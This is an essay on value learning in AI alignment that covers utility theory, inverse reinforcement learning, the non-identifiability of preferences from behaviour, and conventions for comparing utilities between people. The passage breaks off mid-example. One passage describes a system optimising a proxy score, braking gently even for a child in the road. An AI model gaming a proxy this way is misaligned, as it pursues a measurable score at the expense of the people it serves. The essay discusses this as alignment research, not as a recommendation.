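# Value Learning Without Ground Truth: Conventions, Distributions and Human Feedback in Place of a True Utility Function

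## What a true utility function is for, and how it can be missing

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from evidence, such as their choices or stated judgements, instead of following an objective its designers wrote by hand. Most work on it assumes a ground truth, a correct answer about what people want that does not depend on how the system looks for it and that someone could check the result against. This answer is usually a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and an agent prefers the option with the highest expected number.

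Whether people have a true utility function is disputed. If they don't, or if nobody can find it, an AI still needs something to aim at. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several substitutes: conventions that people settle on, averages of one person's values at different times, probability distributions over many utility functions, deliberately restrained optimisation, and human feedback. Judging any of these requires knowing what the true function was supposed to do.

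*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 papers and finds that authors use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. It suggests keeping "values" for what is most general and abstract, "goals" for what values become in a particular setting, and "preferences" for priorities between options. A utility function summarises preferences in this sense, but whether it can also capture values is disputed.

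### Where the numbers come from

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how preferences become numbers. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the gap with lotteries. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and p is adjusted until she doesn't care which she gets. If that happens at p = 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75, which is the expected utility of the gamble (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

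The zero and unit of her utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we multiply each utility by four and add one, Amsterdam moves from 0 to 1, Bangkok from 0.75 to 4, and Cardiff from 1 to 5. Her choices stay the same. Bangkok still beats a coin flip between the other two cities, by 4 to 3 instead of 0.75 to 0.5, and the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is still three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But the ratio of Cardiff's utility to Amsterdam's is five on the new scale and undefined on the old one, so we can't say she finds Cardiff five times as good.

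Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness**: she can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity**: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity**: some gamble between a better and a worse option is exactly as good to her as an option in between.
- **Independence**: mixing the same chance of the same third prize into two options does not reverse her preference between them.

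Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and her utility function is fixed except for its zero point and unit. The function summarises preferences she already has. It doesn't explain why she has them or guarantee that she would stand by them on reflection. A "true" utility function in value learning has to be stronger than this, representing what she really wants with her mistakes removed.

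The arbitrary unit does no harm when one person is choosing for herself. But suppose two travellers have identical scales (0, 0.75, 1), and one must go to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok. Total utility is 1.75 either way. Restating the second traveller's preferences on the 1-to-5 scale, which describes her equally well, breaks the tie without changing anything about either person. Sending her to Cardiff now yields 0.75 + 5 = 5.75, while sending her to Bangkok yields 1 + 4 = 5.

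### What the true function does in value learning

*What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) describes the most demanding version of the project, in which an AI infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The nearest existing technique is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. Much IRL research aims at imitation, and an imitator can at best match the person it watches. Ambitious value learning aims to do better than the person, judged by what the person cares about, so it requires a fact about what the person cares about.

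In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) describes a task in which a child points at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that she will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway and get two. A system that assumed they chose the outcome they wanted would infer that small children prefer fewer treats.

To avoid that, the system needs the idea that the child wants more treats and made a mistake. What she really wants is what the system is trying to infer from her pointing. It is also the standard that makes "prefers two treats" a wrong inference, and the reason to correct the error and give her the five rather than follow her behaviour. Without a true utility function, the target of inference, the standard for error and the reason for correction all need some other basis.

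In practice, systems optimise a proxy, a measurable score used in place of what people really want. In an example from the survey by McKinlay and colleagues, people want self-driving cars to drive safely and smoothly, but that wish is hard to translate into machine language. A designer might instead score the car on how gently it brakes. The score is a decent guide on ordinary roads, but a system that maximises it will also brake gently for a child in the road. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target when someone optimises it hard.

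An inferred utility function can fail in the same way. In the discussion below Shah's essay, one reader objected that learning from data only moves the problem, because somebody still has to specify how to interpret human behaviour. The reader expected that specification to be wrong, and optimising for it to go badly, as Goodhart's law predicts. I think the objection is right as far as it goes, but it also assumes that there is a target.

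Everyone agrees about the child in the road, but when the target is in doubt, it is hard to say what the proxy has diverged from.

### Five ways to lack a ground truth

In the simplest case, a true utility function exists but the evidence cannot identify it. When a child points at treats in a game, the same choice can mean that she wants five treats and made a mistake, or that she wants only two. Watching her play again won't settle which is true without an assumption about how she makes mistakes. Asking people for their reasons helps somewhat. McKinlay and colleagues report an experiment in which a system estimated people's value rankings slightly better from their choices and stated motivations together than from the motivations alone.

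People also want different things, and there is no common scale for comparing their utilities. Even perfect knowledge of both travellers would leave their total utility undefined, because nothing about either of them determines how to convert one's utility into the other's.

Values change over time as well. Another reader of Shah's essay remarked that he would probably hold different values today if he had read two writers in the opposite order. Shah accepted that if different experiences make someone a different person with different values, the search for the true human utility function looks doomed. Starting from the person as she is now avoids some of the difficulty, but her values may still change later. An AI can even change the values it was built to satisfy.

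Then there are values with gaps or contradictions in them. Is it better for two more people to learn to read, or for two more people to live to sixty? Many people have no settled preference, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires one. Contradictions are easier to exhibit. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that work roughly as follows, with a hundred tickets in a draw:

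- Take $2,400 for certain, or a gamble with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Many people take the certain money.
- Take 34 tickets for $2,400, or 33 tickets for $2,500, with nothing on all the rest. Many of the same people now take the $2,500 tickets.

If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be larger than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function over sums of money fits both. Sotala considers such violations well known but far from the most serious problem, and gives more attention to inner conflict, such as that of an addict who wants a drug and wants not to want it.

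Finally, there may be no fact about what people prefer. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala uses the case to show that a list of preferences without the reasons behind them gives no guidance in new circumstances. A more radical reading is that landowners before flight had no preference about aircraft, so even a perfect observer couldn't have found one. Congress had good reasons for its choice, since owners lost little and travellers gained a great deal, but on this reading there was no earlier answer for it to match. A moral realist will reply that those reasons were already the answer, and the example can't settle that disagreement.

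Each failure calls for a different repair.

| What is missing | Which substitute addresses it | What the substitute supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that identifies the function | Probability distributions over utility functions; quantilizers | Several candidates kept in play; a limit on how hard the AI pursues a doubtful one |
| A scale that people share | Conventions; social norms; human feedback from many raters | An agreed exchange rate, agreed conduct, or a way to pool judgements |
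| Values that stay the same | Weighted averages of past, present and future values | One compromise function for the decision at hand |
| Complete and consistent values | Probability distributions over utility functions; recursive quantilizers | Several ways to fill a gap; a way to revise conflicting standards |
| Any fact to discover | Conventions; recursive quantilizers | An agreement or a procedure where the fact would have been |

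A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of mostly safe actions. In a recursive quantilizer, such agents choose the standards and options that later ones use. The pairing in the table is approximate. A probability distribution over utility functions makes sense if one of them is true and nobody knows which. If none is true, the probabilities need some interpretation other than the chance of being right.

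### The argument from context

Discussions of AI alignment sometimes raise the same doubt with a shorter argument. Leaving a party early is usually fine, but if it's your sister's bachelorette party, you should probably stay. A better rule that covers family parties will have its own exceptions, such as falling ill halfway through the evening. According to this argument, some detail of a situation can overturn any value one writes down, so no fixed set of values or inferred utility function will hold in every case.

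This is a strong argument against simple rules. Moral particularists, who deny that morality is best understood through principles, have long argued along these lines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says their chief motivation is that principles have exceptions, and the exceptions often have exceptions too. The same feature can even count for an act in one case and against it in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason at all.

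A utility function, however, can take the whole situation as its input. For example, leaving an ordinary party might score 2 and staying 1, while leaving your sister's party scores −10 and staying 3. Under this single, unchanging function, the better choice is to leave the ordinary party but stay at your sister's. The same approach removes Allais's contradiction. If winning nothing feels worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain, then it is a different outcome from winning nothing when you had no such option, and the two may have different utilities.

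A version of this reply appears in the debate over moral particularism. Nearly everyone in that debate accepts that two situations can differ morally only if they also differ in some other way, so some function must map complete descriptions of situations to moral verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that both sides generally agree that such a function doesn't count as a moral principle, because it is a gigantic list, full of irrelevant detail, that explains nothing. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write the function down, but not to doubt that it exists.

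The argument against a true utility function also relies on something close to one. It works only if staying at the bachelorette party really is the better choice. But if every situation has a better choice in that sense, those choices together are already a ground truth that a learner can match or fail to match. Whether they also form a utility function depends, as before, on whether they contain gaps or contradictions.

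Context does make the function harder to learn. Thirty yes-or-no details can distinguish over a billion situations, and a system will see human behaviour in only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to guess which details matter. The defence also raises a problem, because if any detail may enter the description of an outcome, some utility function fits any behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that expected utility theory then becomes empty as a standard of rationality.

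Shah runs into this problem when answering sceptics. One could in theory rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function surely exists, but a reader replied that the ranking is the hard part, and that whoever did it would keep worrying about mistakes by a standard they could not describe. A function that fits is easy to find, and the dispute is over what would make one of them true. The party example doesn't address that. Someone who doubts the true function has to argue from missing scales, changing or conflicting values, or the absence of any fact of the matter.

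### Correction without a finished theory

Suppose the guest does leave her sister's party at nine. Her sister complains the next day, and after some argument the guest agrees that she should have stayed. Neither has a theory of value, but people still act rightly and wrongly, tell one another so, and sometimes change their minds for what look like good reasons.

Particularists tend to explain this as a skill. The philosopher John McDowell holds that someone who knows what to do knows it by "being a certain kind of person", without applying universal principles. Their opponents point to grammar, which has rules even though a fluent speaker can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical and couldn't state most of those rules. We would therefore expect to see skilled judgement if a hidden ground truth existed, but we might also see it without one.

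Developers already have to work with this uncertainty. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. The document uses "good values" to mean genuine care combined with the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than a fixed set of "correct" values. It also says humans should remain able to correct the model, because training may leave it with harmful values or mistaken views. But a value can only be called mistaken by comparison with something. The comparison was easy with the treats, since the child wanted more of them and would have said so. The two sisters had only each other's reasons to go on, and either of them could have been wrong. An AI that copied such exchanges would copy their errors. To improve on them, it would need some account of what makes a correction an improvement.

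## Why behaviour does not single out a utility function

To tell an improvement from an error, an AI has to separate what people want from how well they pursue it, but behaviour shows the two only in combination. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour is enough to separate them without further assumptions, and argued that favouring simple explanations doesn't help.

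### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner. R gives a number to each action in each situation and serves as the utility function. The planner is everything that turns R into behaviour, including reasoning, habits and biases. Together they produce a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer trying to infer the pair already knows the policy perfectly, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

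Take the child who points at the tray of five treats and therefore gets the tray of two. The sensible explanation pairs a reward for treats with a planner that points at whatever the child wants, even in a game where pointing gives it away. At least three other pairs fit:

- A rational planner, with a reward of 1 for pointing at the five and 0 for pointing at the two. The child does exactly what she wants.
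- An anti-rational planner, which always picks the lowest-scoring action, with the same reward multiplied by −1. Pointing at the five now scores −1, and the child reliably does the worst thing open to her.
- A planner that outputs "point at the five" whatever reward goes in, with a reward of zero for everything. The child has no preferences at all.

An AI serving the first child would leave her alone, one serving the second would move her hand to the other tray, and one serving the third would have nothing to do. The same construction works for an adult's complete policy. Because the third planner ignores the reward function it is given, it fits the behaviour when paired with any reward function. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the AI does next, its loss will be at least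 half the largest possible loss under some reward function it can't exclude.

More data about a person's behaviour does not always reduce uncertainty about their preferences, as a short proof in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows. Suppose two possible worlds generate identical records of a person's behaviour, but the person prefers a different action in each. Any method of guessing the preferred action from the records gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two correct answers add up to at most one, so in at least one world the method is right no more than half the time, however long the records are. The proof covers only passive observation. A reliable statement of preference, or an experiment that changes the situation, can distinguish the two worlds. But a statement is also behaviour, and calling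 it reliable assumes something about the planner that produced it.

### Why simple explanations don't help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same idea to pairs, measuring a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three odd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because each consists of it plus a few lines of code, such as "ignore the reward and do this". They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit the policy.

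The sensible pair has to contain more information, because it records which of a person's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as a mistake also depends on who is judging. When Slovic and Tversky tested Allais's choices in 1974, their subjects disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

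Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, since nobody can write down the sensible pair and measure it. Their other steps are proofs, which hold in any programming language where the few extra lines are short. One of these proofs shows that simplicity can't distinguish the sensible pair from its exact opposite, even if the conjecture is false. Whatever the sensible pair is, putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program barely longer, but the child now hates treats and is bad at avoiding them.

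Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs near the minimum complexity. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses one of them in some situations and another elsewhere can still meet this requirement.

### The usual model of mistakes

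In practice, IRL researchers choose the planner in advance. The most common choice is Boltzmann rationality, on which people usually take the best option and make large mistakes less often than small ones. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / [sum of exp(β × Q(b)) over all available actions b]

Here Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a and acting optimally from then on. The number β measures how consistent her choices are. She chooses at random when β = 0, and almost always takes the best option when β is large.

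With two options, the choice probabilities depend only on β times the gap between the options' Q-values. If five treats are worth 5 to the child, two are worth 2, and β is 1, she should end up with the five about 95% of the time. If she instead points at the five in eight games out of ten, and so gets the two, the odds are four to one in favour of two treats, and β times the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. The inferred value of two treats is then higher than that of five by 1.39 if β = 1, and by 2.77 if β = 0.5. Only a negative β gives the sensible answer, that she wants the five. A negative β is the anti-rational planner again, and researchers exclude it by assumption, which is usually wise but guarantees the wrong conclusion in this game.

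Joel Saarinen, who has surveyed alternatives to a true utility function, wrote that IRL treats behaviour as a perfect display of people's values. Charlie Steiner replied that IRL typically includes a model of how people err, with Boltzmann rationality as the standard one, though he granted that this was still simplistic. Saarinen then asked whether such a model still assumes an ultimate reward function from which people sometimes diverge. It does, because the Boltzmann formula defines mistakes relative to Q-values, so it cannot represent a person who lacks them. It models someone who can't decide between two charities, and gives to each half the time, as exactly indifferent.

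### Which differences matter

Even if people were Boltzmann-rational, several reward functions would fit their behaviour equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions fit the same data, for choices and for several other kinds of data, including the comparisons used in human feedback. Two kinds of change to the reward function have no effect on Boltzmann-rational choices.

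Potential shaping is one way to change a person's rewards without changing which behaviour is best for them. It assigns each situation s a number Φ(s) and replaces each reward R with R + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation), where the discount factor γ is the weight the person gives to a reward one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for a café and 0 everywhere else. Walking into the café now adds 9 to the reward. Walking out on the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9. The two changes cancel, so every route through the café is worth the same as before and nobody has a reason to change course.

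The other change moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average fixed. Suppose a commuter takes a road that is clear on half the days and jammed on the rest. A reward of 5 either way has the same average as 1,000 when the road is clear and −990 when it is jammed, so her choice of road can't reveal which reward is hers.

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the AI acts in the same surroundings as the person, with the same discount factor, because every reward function that fits the person's behaviour then leads to the same policies. It can matter if either one changes. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would weigh a bonus of 9 for entering the café against a penalty of only 5 for leaving, and would take needless detours through it. If the road becomes clear on 60% of days, the second reward function gives it a value of 204 instead of 5.

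Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that after even a tiny change of either kind, the learned reward can, in the worst case, be as far from the true one as their measure of distance allows. A learner need not choose 1,000 and −990 over 5 and 5, but the data don't rule it out.

They also asked how wrong the model of mistakes can be. If the AI only needs to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model works as long as the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. That condition fails in the treats game. If the AI needs to rank all policies correctly, the model can have the wrong β but no other error. The older assumption that people act perfectly leaves no room for error at all.

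Sometimes even complete evidence about a person's reward function wouldn't settle how to help her. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone who discounts hyperbolically, dividing any reward t steps away by 1 + t. Hyperbolic discounting fits human choices better than the exponential discounting in most IRL models. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1 for her, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30. At home, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys it. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such people doesn't generally reveal enough to identify the correct optimal policy. They also note that "better" has no unambiguous meaning in cases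 like this one. Her reward function is the same at home and at the gym, but it doesn't settle whether an AI should help her to exercise or let her leave.

Recent work mostly accepts the ambiguity and adds a restriction to narrow it. Behaviour reveals only differences between Q-values, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if researchers fix the reward of one action in every situation, they can calculate the rest. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most places. A reward that is the same for everything fits any behaviour, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) picks the reward that best separates the people observed from a baseline known, or assumed, to be much worse.

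Fixing one action's reward is as harmless as choosing the zero on a temperature scale, provided the surroundings don't change. An assumption about how people err is less innocent, because it can affect which preferences we infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning and whose average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks towards zero. Her behaviour reveals which action she prefers in each situation, but generally not how she ranks the others. Assuming Boltzmann rationality lets us infer much more, but a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every action, which real people don't.

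### Learning the mistakes from data

If nobody knows the right planner, perhaps an AI can learn it along with the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people walking around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some walkers were rational, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, planned long detours around them, or overestimated or underestimated the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve types in all.

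A neural network learned to predict the walkers' moves from a map and its rewards. The rewards inferred for a new map were those under which the network best predicted the moves on it. The score was the share of the available true reward that a perfect planner would collect if it optimised the inferred rewards.

To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues assumed that a walker plans in the same way on similar maps. That assumption isn't enough, because a walker who minimises the opposite reward on every map would behave identically. One version of their system was therefore also trained on 7,000 maps with the true rewards marked. The other version was given no true rewards, but its network was first trained to imitate a rational planner and then adjusted from there.

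| What the system assumed or learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Walkers are perfectly rational | 67% |
| Walkers are Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Planner learned from maps with known rewards | 90% |
| Planner learned from a rational starting point | 86% |
| Planner learned without that starting point | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without some push towards rationality, the network could still predict moves, but the rewards it inferred were nearly useless.

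Learning the planner did better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was an inaccurate planner. On rational walkers, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, against about 87% for the learned versions. The exact algorithm, which assumed rational walkers, also beat the learned planners on every biased walker without noise, though it fell to 9% on a rational walker with noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that AI systems would need a mixture of learning and known human biases for the foreseeable future. They could calculate these scores only because they had written the true rewards themselves, which nobody can do for real people.

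Later work found that mistakes can help an observer infer rewards if the observer knows their form. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a walker near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational walker avoids the hole whatever the rewards are, so her path reveals nothing about them. An over-optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can infer which one is larger.

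### Adding normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the AI beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. Observation alone cannot supply these. People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must already share such assumptions.

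Looking inside someone's head doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only four tens would beat, and Bob has been betting with great confidence, but she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided its variable names meant what they seemed to mean, but the variables in a brain have no labels.

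*Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an early version of Armstrong's wider agenda, proposes building a single reward function from one person's conflicting values. For example, someone may like bacon but also want to stay slim. The AI estimates how strongly he holds each value, from signs such as how often he indulges and how ashamed he is afterwards, and adds the two rewards, weighted by those estimates. If he has never thought about liposuction, the AI predicts what opinion he would form. But his opinion may depend on whether the description begins "lazy people can cheat by" or "efficient people can optimise by". The AI would therefore average over futures in which he forms his opinion without undue influence, though the proposal does not specify what counts as undue.

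Some of the proposal's choices are explicitly arbitrary. It aims for an adequate result, one that isn't disastrous by the person's current values and in which his strongest values usually keep a strong influence. Two designers could meet this standard with different formulas, and no fact about the bacon-lover would make one of them correct. The choice of formula is therefore a convention, though the standard rules out many conventions. The assumption that children like treats has more support, since almost everyone shares it and the children would agree. It may well be true, but the children's pointing didn't establish it. An AI could try to learn such assumptions from people, but it would then need assumptions about how to learn them, a regress that recursive quantilizers are meant to handle.

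### Learning one's own values

People often talk as if they had discovered something about what they value. For example, someone who thought she wanted power may find that she can't bear to step on others to get it. The alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell take such talk seriously and propose that the brain treats its own reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust, as evidence about the person's values, and learns about those values much as it learns about anything else.

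*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* explains what this evidence could be about. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can be right or wrong about him because many books and films describe him consistently. In the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly describes her reward signals. If she discovers that she dislikes trampling on people, and her signals had indicated this all along, she has learned about her values. If the signals change permanently when she has children, her values have changed. A drug rush is more like a fault in the signals, as when half a television screen turns blue and the viewer sensibly concludes that the set is broken.

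Unlike a choice of formula, this account could restore a fact about what someone values. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that reward signals may not compress in this way, in which case the sceptic about values would be right. The account also answers some hard questions. A commenter brought up rats that dislike salt until they are starved of it and then seek it out. Their values may have changed, or they may have valued a healthy salt balance all along. On this account, the correct description is the more compact one, which one could check.

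The drug rush is a harder case. As another commenter observed, some users say the drug has hijacked them and others say they love it. In either case, a compact description of the signals will include the rush and its cause, but it need not classify the rush as part of the person's values or as interference with them. This is much the same problem as separating reward from planner, which simplicity couldn't do for behaviour. Reward signals are better evidence than behaviour, because a plainly pleasant signal makes it harder to claim that the child hates treats, but someone still has to decide which signals count.

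## Conventions for comparing one person's utility with another's

Even an AI that solved these problems and knew two people's utility functions exactly couldn't tell whether a gain to one of them outweighed a loss to the other. *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others* (Narens and Skyrms, 2018) describes a couple, Adam and Eve, with dishes to wash. Eve would do them, but Adam volunteers because he judges that washing up makes little difference to him and that Eve really hates it. People make such interpersonal comparisons all the time. Narens and Skyrms suggest that these comparisons rest on a convention, a stable agreement that could have been different and that no prior fact makes correct.

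### Why knowing each other is not enough

As with the two travellers, the difficulty is that the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. The zeros don't matter, because Adam and Eve only compare differences, such as Adam's loss if he washes up and Eve's loss if she does. Suppose a person's range is the distance between their best and worst outcomes, and that Adam would lose 0.5 of his range by washing up and Eve 0.2 of hers. If the two ranges are worth the same, Eve loses less and should wash up. If her range is worth four times his, her loss is 0.8 on his scale, so he should wash up. The two losses are equal when her range is worth 2.5 times his.

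Even if Adam knew every gamble Eve would accept to get out of the dishes, he couldn't tell whether the right number is 1 or 4, because none of the choices she makes for herself depend on it.

Long agreement between Adam and Eve wouldn't settle how their utilities compare either, as Narens and Luce (1983) proved in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*. If Adam doubles Eve's utilities before comparing them with his own, and Eve halves his before comparing them with hers, they will agree on every question about which of them minds something more. The same holds if he applies any other increasing function and she applies its inverse. They could also ask which of two arrangements is better for them jointly. If they answer by adding their utilities, this narrows the possible conversions to straight lines, but it leaves open the slope, which is the exchange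 rate they need.

### Extended preferences

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1953 that people have preferences about being one another. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) illustrates the idea with two diners, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. She can have this preference without ever being able to act on it, just as a sick person can prefer to be well without being able to recover. If Makena can rank gambles over such alternatives, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method puts both diners' utilities on one scale, so she can compare a gain for one with a gain for the other.

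Laurence may have a different extended preference. Harsanyi held that everyone has the same extended preferences at a deep enough level, and Broome discusses an influential argument that this must be so if we define them widely enough. Greaves and Lederman think the claim is false, at least on the usual undemanding idea of what it takes to be rational and well informed. They also argue that any theory of well-being built on extended preferences has one of three problems: it overrides people's preferences about their own lives, leaves a great many lives incomparable, or ties well-being to preferences by a chain that never reaches a foundation.

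*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) allows people's extended preferences to differ. If they do, somebody has to combine them. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2017) shows that combining them is limited by a result related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which no method of combining people's rankings meets a short list of modest conditions. The paper recommends dropping the condition that the ranking of two options must not depend on which other options are available.

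Narens and Skyrms use extended preferences but do not assume that they match from person to person. In their model, Adam and Eve start with different exchange rates between their utilities, then talk to each other.

### How two exchange rates meet

Adam's extended utility function, u, covers Eve's outcomes as well as his own. It gives him a tradeoff constant:

a₀ = [u(Emax) − u(Emin)] / [u(Amax) − u(Amin)]

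The numerator is the difference between Eve's best and worst outcomes as Adam sees it, and the denominator is the same difference for Adam himself. If each person's range counts as one unit, Adam multiplies Eve's utility differences by a₀ to put them on his scale. Eve's constant for the same conversion from her units to his, e₀, comes from her extended utility function, v. Both constants are ratios of differences, so changing the zero or unit of u or v doesn't affect them.

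If a₀ = 1 and e₀ = 4, Adam and Eve each think the other should wash the dishes, so neither does. If the constants were swapped, each would insist on washing them, believing that the other minded more. In both cases the gap between the constants, d₀ = |a₀ − e₀|, is 3.

When they notice the disagreement, they discuss it. Eve may admit that the dishes aren't so bad, and Adam may admit that he hadn't realised how much she minded. Each constant moves, and the gap changes from d to f(d). Narens and Skyrms call f an accommodation function if it meets three conditions:

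- f is continuous, so it has no jumps.
- f(0) = 0, so people who agree go on agreeing.
- f(d) < d for every positive d, so any disagreement shrinks.

They prove that the gap then converges to zero. It falls every round and can't go below zero, so it approaches some limit, r. Because f is continuous, f(d) approaches f(r) as d approaches r. f(d) is the next gap, which also approaches r, so f(r) = r. Since f(d) is smaller than d for every positive d, r must be 0.

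Without continuity, a gap can keep shrinking and never close. Suppose f(d) = 1 + (d − 1)/2 when d is above 1, and f(d) = d/2 otherwise. A gap of 2 falls to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, and so on. The couple would halve a gap of exactly 1, but their concessions become so small that they never reach it. Narens and Skyrms remark that they could have required monotonicity instead of continuity. If that only means that a larger gap now leads to a larger gap next time, it isn't enough, because this function has that property and the gap still doesn't close.

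If Adam closes 1/8 of the gap each round and Eve closes 2/8, the gap shrinks to 5/8 of its previous size each time, and the constants meet at 2. If they swap speeds, the gap shrinks just as fast, but the constants meet at 3.

| Round | Adam slow: a, e | Adam fast: a, e | Gap in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.38, 3.25 | 1.75, 3.63 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 1.61, 2.78 | 2.22, 3.39 | 1.17 |
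| 3 | 1.76, 2.49 | 2.51, 3.24 | 0.73 |
| Limit | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 0 |

Adam and Eve agree on who should wash the dishes before they agree on the constant. If Adam moves slowly, both constants are below 2.5 after three rounds, so both think Eve should wash. If he moves fast, both are above 2.5 after three rounds, so both think he should. In each case, the person who yields less avoids the washing-up. In general, if Adam closes a share s of the gap each round and Eve a share t, they meet at a₀ + (e₀ − a₀) × s/(s + t). Depending on their speeds, this can be anywhere between their opening positions, a₀ and e₀.

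The result also depends on the direction in which they write the conversion. If they instead discuss how to convert Adam's units into Eve's, their opening positions become 1 and 1/4, which express the same opinions as before. When Adam is the fast one, they meet at 1/2. This makes Eve's range worth twice Adam's rather than three times, and Eve is back at the sink. They could avoid this by averaging the logarithms of their constants, but neither person's preferences give them a reason to.

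### When a third person arrives

Narens and Skyrms then add a third person, Susanne. Adam and Eve multiply Eve's utilities by 2 to convert them to Adam's scale. Adam and Susanne separately agree to multiply Adam's by 2 to convert them to Susanne's. Converting Eve's utilities to Susanne's scale by way of Adam's therefore means multiplying by 4, but Eve and Susanne have agreed between themselves to multiply by 3.

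This contradiction can make a decision impossible. Suppose weeding would lower Eve's utility by 0.2 of her range, Adam's by 0.38 of his and Susanne's by 0.7 of hers, and they want whoever minds least to do it.

- On Adam's scale, Eve's loss is 0.4 and his is 0.38, so Eve minds more than Adam.
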